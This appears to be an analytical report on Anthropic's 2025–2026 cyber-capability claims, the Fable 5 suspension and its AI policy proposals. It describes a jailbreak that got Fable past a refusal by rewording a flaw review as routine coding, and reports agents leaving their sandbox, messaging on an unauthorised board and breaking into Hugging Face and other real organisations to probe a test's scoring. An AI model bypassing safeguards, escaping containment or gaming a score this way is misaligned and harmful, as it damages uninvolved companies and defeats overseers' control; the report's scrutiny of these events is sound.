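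But Anthropic then concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups could "now potentially perform large-scale attacks of this nature". Its evidence concerned a well-funded, professionally run group that had built its own software to direct Claude and still got into only a handful of 30 targets. The case provides almost no evidence about whether amateurs could do the same. Anthropic, which sells AI, also advised security teams to start using it for defence. The claim about less experienced groups is the closest the document comes to hype.

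Security researchers complained mainly about missing technical evidence. Companies that report an attack usually publish traces of it, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or the fingerprints of their files, so that others can search their own records. Anthropic published none. It said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and the affected organisations, and ordinary tools leave fewer distinctive traces. But the public had to take Anthropic's word for the Chinese connection, the degree of autonomy and the number of successes, so the account remains unproven, though the missing evidence doesn't show that it is false.

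Later evidence has made the claim more believable but hasn't confirmed the details. A malware research index lists 37 numbered groups under the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Those cases also come from Anthropic, and the list doesn't show how much of the work AI did in any of them. Independent tests of newer models, described below, are more useful because they show AI completing long attacks by itself.

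Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the November report by calling for tougher regulation, and LeCun told him he was "being played". According to The Decoder, LeCun thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open-source competitors. He was right that the report left a lot unproven. But it would have been an odd way to argue for restricting open models, since the attackers had used Claude, which is closed. Supporters of restrictions could answer that Anthropic was able to catch the group and cut it off only because Claude is closed, but Anthropic didn't make that argument in the report. It asked for better detection, stronger safeguards and more sharing of information about threats, and proposed no law.

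### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public, much as OpenAI had held back GPT-2 when Amodei worked there. Anthropic said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do things its owner wouldn't allow. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. It later added about 40 more companies.

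Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb, then offering a $100 million shelter only to the customers you pick. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* noted that there was still no independent way to verify Anthropic's claims. Altman's company competes with Anthropic for customers, and his comparison doesn't show that the danger was inflated. His point about choosing customers would hold even if the danger were real. The chosen firms got a head start on securing their software, and foreign governments and businesses soon pressed for the same access.

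Other critics examined Anthropic's own test results, including a test of whether its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 1 per cent of the time and Mythos 72 per cent. But Anthropic ran the test on an imitation of the browser that lacked some of its critical defences, and Mythos nearly always used the same two flaws, which programmers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4 per cent of the time. Mythos may also have come across the two flaws in its training data.

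These details weaken the claim but don't refute it. Both models faced the same imitation browser with the same flaws, so the jump from 1 to 72 per cent is a fair comparison. It shows that Mythos was far better at exploiting a good flaw when one was there. The 4.4 per cent suggests that good flaws were scarce in that browser, and that the larger figure is a poor guide to how Mythos would do against a fully defended and updated one. Repeating the 72 per cent alone was misleading, even though Anthropic had published the rest.

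Critics also cited an independent analysis in which much smaller open models found many of the flaws that Mythos had found. How much this shows depends on whether the analysts gave those models whole programs or just the relevant passages, since finding a flaw in a whole program is much harder than saying what is wrong with the right passage. Gary Marcus also objected, in a May piece called "Misplaced panic over AI progress". Panic can be misplaced even when a capability is real, if defenders get to use it first, and Glasswing's stated purpose was to give them that chance.

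Some suspected that Anthropic was describing a model it wasn't ready to sell, to build excitement before its stock market listing. But dozens of outside companies were using Mythos that spring, so it plainly worked, and Anthropic put a version on general sale about two months later. Anthropic may have needed that time to build safeguards, or to finish the product while giving a flattering reason for the delay. Tests of what the model could do matter more than guesses about the delay.

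The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the most informative of these tests. It had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a later version of Mythos in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Finishing even three times is impressive, because small chances of failure at each step add up over a long task. If the steps were independent and a model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at about 96 per cent of them to finish three times in ten. In real attempts, though, a model can often go back and try again. The test used a simulated network, whereas a real company's security staff may notice an intruder and respond, so it doesn't establish how Mythos would do against a well-defended target. But it does answer the suspicion that Anthropic had made the ability up, because an outside body with no product to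 sell watched the model carry out a long attack from beginning to end.

GPT-5.5, a competitor's model that was publicly available by June, did exactly as well as the first version of Mythos, which weakens the claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous. The later version of Mythos did better, but ten attempts are too few to be sure of much. If it were really no better than GPT-5.5, it would still lead by at least three successes nearly one time in five by chance. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

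So the ability was real, and Anthropic's lead was short, small, or both. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, drew a similar conclusion in a June Guardian article quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Anthropic Fable saga proves we have opened AI Pandora's box* (2026). He thought Mythos might be the most capable model of its kind then, but that better supporting software could bring other models to a similar level. He assumed rival companies were no more than a few months behind and open-source models less than a year. On that view, withholding Mythos gave defenders a few months, which is useful if they spend the time fixing vulnerabilities.

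Schneier's estimate also allows a test of the April alarm. If open models reach Mythos's level by mid-2027 and serious attacks don't increase, the alarm will look exaggerated. Anthropic could reply that the repairs had worked, which would be hard to disprove without a count of what the partners fixed.

### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Both were offline by the night of 12 June.

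In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain government approval before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, wherever that person lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order stood for 18 days. The government lifted it on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and users got Fable back on 1 July.

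Amazon started the events, although it is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because he feared attacks on banks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

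The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 pm on the Friday and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or take the model down, and that he had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

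That depends on what the bypass let people do, and the evidence suggests it wasn't much. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report. The researchers asked Fable to review software with known or deliberately planted flaws for security problems, and it refused. When they reworded the request as ordinary programming work, it repaired the code. They then took several more steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes her view that this "should never have triggered an export control". She told Axios that defenders need AI to do exactly this work. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't wholly independent, but her account can be compared with other evidence.

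Anthropic later ran the comparison itself and says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check it, and a false claim about a competitor's public model would have been easy to expose.

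Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the classifier also refuses more harmless requests. The company had described the problem as a borderline case, then fixed it within about two weeks. The order might never have come if Anthropic had offered that fix on the Friday morning. A source familiar with the government's thinking said as much to Axios and called Anthropic "overly confident".

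The government had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. The firm widely named in the press denied any such link. Semafor's source also mentioned a suspicion that a China-linked group had obtained Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this during the talks about Fable. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) put personal hostility at the centre of its account. *The US government's Anthropic models ban was never about an AI jailbreak* (Whittaker, 2026) rejected the official explanation outright.

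### Whether Anthropic's warnings caused the ban

Many people saw the suspension as poetic justice. One widely copied article was headlined *Anthropic's safety warnings may have just backfired*, and Axios wrote that the company had spooked the administration and the public with its own model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic had told everyone for two months that it had built something too dangerous to release, so it had little reason to be surprised when a government believed it.

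The best evidence for this comes from an administration official, who told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't pass the bar Mythos had set. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every leading company's models, but officials restricted only Anthropic's, despite its argument that competitors' models could do the same thing. The government had come to believe that Mythos was in a class of its own, as Anthropic had been saying since April. Sacks added that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

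But a government that already disliked the company might have treated it the same way without any warnings. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post, argued that there was a pattern of unfair action against Anthropic going back to the Pentagon dispute, and noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had linked the two episodes. Sacks denied any connection.

Two weeks later, Altman agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the administration had approved, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. OpenAI had no feud with the White House and had mocked fear-based marketing in the spring, so the request suggests that a sufficiently capable model would have attracted the government's attention sooner or later. This is only modest evidence, because officials had already become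 used to intervening with Anthropic.

The warnings probably did contribute, mainly by drawing officials' attention to Anthropic and shaping how they interpreted Amazon's call. They didn't cause the jailbreak, the phone calls, the argument over the Korean firm or the 90-minute deadline. Officials would have known what the model could do even if Anthropic had never discussed it publicly, because the company had told the government several times that Fable was coming and had worked with American and British officials on testing its safeguards.

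*Who pulls the plug*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that Anthropic's defence is contradictory because a company can't say its model is uniquely dangerous and also that a jailbreak in it gives no meaningful advantage over public alternatives. Both can be true if the jailbreak unlocks only abilities that public models also have. Anthropic said this was true of the jailbreak Amazon's researchers found. It claims that no one had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up the whole range of dangerous abilities.

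The lawyers had a stronger related point, that building strong safeguards is different from not deploying the risk at all. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, Anthropic said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It was relying on making jailbreaks difficult and catching them quickly. That may be a reasonable bet, but it means that in June Anthropic was selling the public a close relative of the model it had considered too dangerous for them in April, while expecting someone to get past the safeguards eventually.

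Anthropic's description of the danger had not changed much. On the day the order ended, it wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". Herrera and Nolan described Anthropic as claiming "superhuman" hacking skills, which is a stronger claim. The British results for the earlier Mythos make it plausible that Mythos 5 was ahead of every other model, but they also show how close the competition was. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, says that using Fable made GPT-5.5 feel "small and dumb", and accepts that the cautious release had been justified. However, one person's impression of a chatbot is not much evidence about hacking.

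### The break-ins of 2026

Until July 2026, the public evidence that AI could carry out long attacks by itself came mostly from simulations and from Anthropic's own reports. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration", published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

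Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported this in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests".

These incidents support the warnings about capability. The targets were live systems of companies that hadn't agreed to any test, so the objection that a simulation is easier than the real world no longer applies. The incidents also make the 2025 espionage report seem more plausible, though they don't confirm Anthropic's percentages. A model that can break into an organisation by accident could presumably have done much of the work for deliberate attackers.

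It is less clear what they show about AI escaping human control. LeCun blames the sandboxes, and he has a point, since OpenAI had told its agents to attack something and a better sandbox would have stopped them. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR thought they did it mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. This is uncomfortably close to the behavior of the boat in Clark's speech, which ignored the race and went after the points, except that the agents attacked a real company.

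A program that gets around its restrictions to raise its score is a familiar engineering problem, and it is more dangerous when the program is good at getting around them. The incidents are good evidence of that danger. But none of them required a model to be alive or have wishes of its own, so they are almost no evidence for Clark's remark that a self-aware system would eventually start thinking about how it wanted to be designed.

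The break-ins also count against the idea that only Anthropic's models are dangerous, or that Anthropic is the only company careful enough to handle the danger. OpenAI's agents were behind the most dramatic case. Anthropic's own intrusions dated back to April, the month it announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and they happened because its staff had misconfigured the tests. A company that had invented the threat to sell its services would probably not have let its models break into three organisations, or announced it afterwards. But the disclosure casts doubt on the belief behind Anthropic's strategy, that it will be more careful than other companies.

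## Whom the rules Anthropic asks for would favour

After the break-ins of 2026, many lawmakers wanted new rules, and Anthropic already had proposals. It has taken positions on AI legislation since 2024, so anyone who suspects it of regulatory capture can check who would have to follow the rules it supported, what compliance would cost them, and whether Anthropic would have to comply too.

Sacks and Miller describe capture as a strict rule that small firms can't afford. But the 17 experts on American AI policy whom Wei and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) mainly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals and neglected others. Fifteen of them said companies gain influence by setting the agenda, steering officials towards some problems and away from others. The sample is small,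 and the interviews record what experts fear rather than what has happened. Still, they raise a possibility that Sacks leaves out, that a company could call loudly for rules and then bargain for weak ones.

### Two California bills and a moratorium

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied mainly to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model. They would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. In July Anthropic told the legislature that it would support the bill only with changes. It asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from suing a developer before a disaster had happened. Legislators made several of the changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain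 of this". Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

Anthropic neither quite opposed the bill, as Gizmodo says it did, nor endorsed it. Anthropic's changes made the bill easier on the few companies it would have covered, including Anthropic, and did nothing to hurt small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all spoke against the bill, which would be strange if it had protected big companies from small ones.

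SB 53, which became law in 2025, is milder. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies that train such models must still publish basic information and report serious incidents, so the exemption Amodei cites is large but not total. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

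SB 53 put little burden on Anthropic, because its safety policy had been public since 2023. In a commentary on Amodei's November essay, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that the company wrote a separate compliance document for California alongside its real policy. He takes this as a sign that a company can file one policy to satisfy the law while following another. If he is right, a rival could do the same with a few competent lawyers, so the law would do little to hurt Anthropic's competitors, though it may not prevent disasters well either.

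Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is harder to explain by self-interest. The moratorium would have freed Anthropic from SB 53 and similar state laws without imposing federal duties in their place. The Senate removed it in July 2025.

The best argument that this stance harms start-ups is the number of state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed. A small company that sells across the country has to find out which of those laws apply to it. But most of them have nothing to do with frontier models. The trade group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra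 tax revenue, based on the group's assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

### What a fixed cost does to two companies

RedState objected that the $500 million exemption ends just as a challenger becomes a threat. How much this matters depends on what compliance costs, and I can find no reliable estimate. The earlier example in this report assumed $20 million a year, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year.

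| Yearly cost | Share of revenue at $500 million | Share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue ($4.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million (assumed) | 4 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| $200 million (Accenture's reported fee) | 40 per cent | 4.3 per cent |

Anthropic's revenue has grown since 2025, so the costs would now be a smaller share of it. A bill for 40 per cent of revenue would put most companies out of business, but a newcomer with one or two models wouldn't need a contract that size and would probably be much closer to the top row. Even there, the newcomer's burden would be about nine times Anthropic's, and it would begin all at once. A company that grew from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would add $20 million in costs.

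Lawmakers could avoid this by charging each company a fraction of its revenue above the threshold. At half a per cent, the company with $501 million in revenue would pay $5,000 and one with $4.6 billion would pay $20.5 million. They could also have the government supply the evaluators, which Amodei says he would accept. Either change would address RedState's criticism better than the exemption does.

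Compliance costs are probably not the main barrier to challengers, though. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. A run of 10²⁷, which is roughly where Sacks puts today's frontier, would cost about $1.4 billion. Compliance at $20 million a year is small next to that. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but don't address the markets around them, including data and cloud computing. It calls for a new agency that would promote competition as well as require safety tests. A company that rents out computing power can gain from a shortage of it whatever Congress decides about AI safety.

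### The bill that leaked

In June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay accompanying Anthropic's proposals for federal law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic then turned the proposals into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

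*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the terms of the draft. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The AI company could pay them if the fee didn't depend on the result.

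The loudest complaints came from people who usually share Anthropic's stated aims. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker and argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. He thought it read as though Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or a common standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

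The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Replacing three state rulebooks with one would save every large developer money but would not help a start-up that the state laws already exempt.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that weekend. Mowshowitz quotes his reply and argues with it point by point. Cimino said the company had always wanted any federal override to be narrow, and that it would rewrite the passage to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. On blocking, he wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, with a safeguard against abuse, and he accepted that the bar can't be so high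 that nobody uses the power.

Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also says the July attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have triggered anything in the draft, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. He seems to be right about blocking but wrong about reporting, because Cimino says the draft requires a company to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. The draft also lets a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz calls a big improvement.

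The officials who suspended Fable 5 in June could not easily have done so under these terms. Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to convince a judge that 50 people were about to die, and a jailbreak that helped programmers repair known flaws would hardly have done that. Anthropic had more reason than any other company to want that protection. Cimino says, however, that the draft doesn't replace the government's export controls, which Lutnick used. If he is right, the draft would have left Anthropic exposed to a repeat of June. He is wrong if the draft's ban on suspensions by other officials covers export orders, and Anthropic, which drafted the bill, should be able to say whether it does.

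Bullock offered a more charitable reason for the draft bill's weak blocking power, in remarks collected by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said a person who takes safety seriously might not trust this administration with an emergency shutdown switch, because a president who dislikes one AI company could easily abuse it. He called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and gave Anthropic some credit for writing one when other leading developers hadn't. He thought its rules on evaluators' access to information were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, but judged the draft weaker than that act overall.

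Anthropic's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the draft represented proposals the company had been making since June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. This is only partly reassuring, because Amodei had asked in June for a government that could block dangerous models, and the draft allows that in principle but makes it very difficult in practice. The episode is the best evidence in this report that Anthropic has bargained for rules that suit it, and these rules suited it because they were weak. That is close to what the experts in the 2024 interviews feared and nearly the reverse of what Sacks alleges.

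### Where the frontier begins

Part of the draft does support Sacks's version. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post of 17 October, in which he pointed out that the draft counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

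Sacks returned to this after Amodei's November essay, in the post that contrasted high-minded words with mercenary deeds. Amodei had written that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Sacks replied, in a passage that Hot Air quotes, that current frontier models take about 10²⁷ operations, so the draft's threshold is 1 per cent of that. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act set theirs at 10²⁶.

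On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. The cost will fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will cover more companies each year. Sacks is right that this is an odd frontier threshold for a company that wants to spare small developers.

His conclusion holds only if the compute line applies on its own. RedState, which is critical of Anthropic, says the company's proposed rules also set a minimum for AI revenue or research spending. If so, a start-up could cross 10²⁵ without being covered by the rules, and the low line would mainly affect rich companies with modest models. Sacks doesn't mention this condition in his posts. Cimino should have included the compute line among the four criticisms he answered, because it bears most directly on the charge of hurting start-ups. Anthropic would lose nothing if the line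 were raised to 10²⁶.

### Slowing the leaders

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that Trump attacked, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, especially China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

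*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, suggests five principles for a law: risk assessments, mandatory tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general power to hold back models too capable for their safeguards. The essay goes further than the leaked draft in several ways. The government could block a model for posing an "unacceptable risk", even if the danger weren't imminent. It would also license outside testers. Federal law would mostly set minimum standards that states could add to, and obeying it wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

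That last point counts against the view that Amodei is writing law for his own convenience, since protection from lawsuits is among the things a large company would most like to get from Congress. But publishing an essay is less of a commitment than backing a bill. Trahan had already announced on 19 November that the FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws survive, so Amodei was catching up with Congress on this point. The next text that Anthropic's lobbyists hand out will be better evidence of what the company wants.

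The speed limit is the most concrete proposal. After a company trains a significantly more capable frontier model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though these are the middles of very wide ranges. Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait.

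The proposal doesn't specify what a model has to be "significantly" more capable than, and which companies would lose most depends on the answer. If the comparison is with the best model anywhere, the wait would slow the leader and let everyone else catch up. If it is with the company's previous model, followers would have to wait too, and the leader would keep its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of two or three months would be about as long as the lead.

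On either reading, the wait most hurts companies that rely heavily on their own AI for research. Anthropic is one, since Claude writes most of its code. Critics on social media drew the opposite conclusion in November. One wrote that Anthropic had missed its schedule and wanted the law to make competitors wait until it caught up. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and said the latest ranked first on one index of coding agents, so the suspicion isn't absurd. But other critics say Anthropic wants to protect its lead, and the two groups can't both be right about the same month.

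Amodei also prefers blocking unsafe models to capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research, while Lifland's group favours caps. This choice matters more to the question of advantage than the waiting period does. A cap would bind the companies with the most chips, which are usually bigger than Anthropic. A rule that lets a company proceed once its safeguards are good enough rewards the companies best at building and documenting safeguards, and Anthropic has worked on both for years. Amodei says he hopes the company's experience can "help to demonstrate to lawmakers how safety-based pacing might work in practice". If lawmakers copied Anthropic's procedures, only Anthropic would already have paid to set them up. This doesn't make the rule a bad one, since its purpose is to reward safe companies, and Anthropic's own misconfigured tests show that it too could fail to meet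 the rule.

The American Conservative compares the plan to a cartel, citing the trade associations that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed in the 1930s. They would have kept prices high, and Swope tailored the scheme to companies with at least 50 employees. The magazine also points to Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" from competition law for some safety conversations. Like some critics on the left, it suspects that companies losing money want a slowdown so that they can spend less.

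The waiver deserves this suspicion because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to slow down is an agreement to compete less, whatever the reason. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means that no company should fall behind for being careful, but a cartel's members could say the same. The waiver would be much easier to defend if an official attended each meeting and a record of it were published.

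Amodei's proposed limits would make a weak cartel, though, because they would not keep newcomers out. They would restrict the leading companies and leave smaller companies and Chinese developers free to catch up. Hot Air reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, and that Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper than American ones. Customers who tired of waiting for Anthropic could switch to other developers.

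Other critics think the plan is too gentle. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". A ban would hurt Anthropic more than anything it has proposed.

### Open models and Chinese chips

The July 2026 letter against restricting open-weight models is a harder case for the company. Jensen Huang of Nvidia led it, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Google and OpenAI, its main rivals in closed models, both signed. Axios said this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on.

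Critics take Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter against restrictions on open models as evidence that it wants to get rid of cheap competition. But Google and OpenAI would also gain if open models disappeared, and they signed. Signing required little of them, since both already publish some open models and neither had to change a product. Amodei opposes a ban but wants open models tested once they come near the frontier, so he couldn't easily sign a letter against restrictions. The refusal therefore fits both his stated view and the company's interest.

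His proposals would still burden open developers more, even if they never mention them. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so a regulator could stop an open model only before its release. Open developers also earn less from each user, which makes any fixed cost harder to bear. Open models have defensive uses too. According to The American Conservative, Claude's safeguards prevented Hugging Face from using it to decode what the agents had done in the July attack, so Hugging Face turned to GLM, a Chinese open model. Regulators would have to take the loss of such uses into account in any rule that delayed models like GLM.

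The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that Amodei wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end remote access from China to data centres. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. Critics told Axios that distillation is ordinary practice and that Anthropic is in a poor position to complain, having paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

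These measures would bind chipmakers, cloud companies and Chinese developers, while the rest of Amodei's programme would bind Anthropic along with its competitors. They are the only part for which Anthropic would give up almost nothing, since it already refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. They also address the main weakness in the pacing plan. If American companies slowed down and China didn't, Anthropic would lose customers to models like Kimi, but with fewer chips Chinese developers would slow down as well. Amodei makes this argument openly in terms of national safety, saying that a longer American lead leaves room for caution, which may be true. These measures are also the part of his programme whose benefits to Anthropic are easiest to see.

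### The evaluators

Hot Air and The American Conservative both claim the evaluators Amodei favours are friends of the company. The American Conservative's example is METR, which Amodei named in September. It says Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, and that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is Amodei's brother-in-law, now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports METR's reply that it takes no money from AI companies. The article doesn't say how much Open Philanthropy gave or when, and a grant from a foundation that Karnofsky helped to start isn't a payment from Anthropic. But the connection is close enough that any law giving METR an official role should require it to publish its funding.

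METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its connections are. It has twice publicly faulted Anthropic's reports on automated research, which an evaluator paid by a friend probably would not have done. But its criticisms have mostly pointed toward more alarm, which Amodei's proposals depend on, and an evaluator can be independent of a company's money and still share its outlook. The remedy is to have several evaluators with different views, including some who doubt that the danger is great.

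The reported Accenture contract is a more ordinary problem, because a company that receives $200 million a year from a client has a reason to keep that client happy. Critics of financial auditors have made the same point for decades. Cimino says Anthropic is still working on how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks whoever is likely to go easy on it. Having the government choose the evaluator, or pay for it, would solve most of this. Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which officials work inside the banks they oversee.

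Hot Air goes further, claiming that Anthropic has built or funded the only infrastructure that could do the job. But the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos, is a government body. Amodei also wants the American government's own AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to set the thresholds. Mowshowitz makes a better complaint, that the embedded evaluators haven't received the full access Amodei promised because the companies have trade secrets to protect. If that continues, the evaluators' lack of access to documents will matter more than their friendships.

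Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, raises the opposite worry. He says Amodei spends pages on how to make AI behave but none on how to restrain the officials who would have the power to switch it off. The Fable affair shows why this matters. Amodei does ask for a defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so immature.

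### The money in politics

Besides lobbying, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Political committees that promote AI had raised more than $100 million by October 2025. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a report by Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz quotes.

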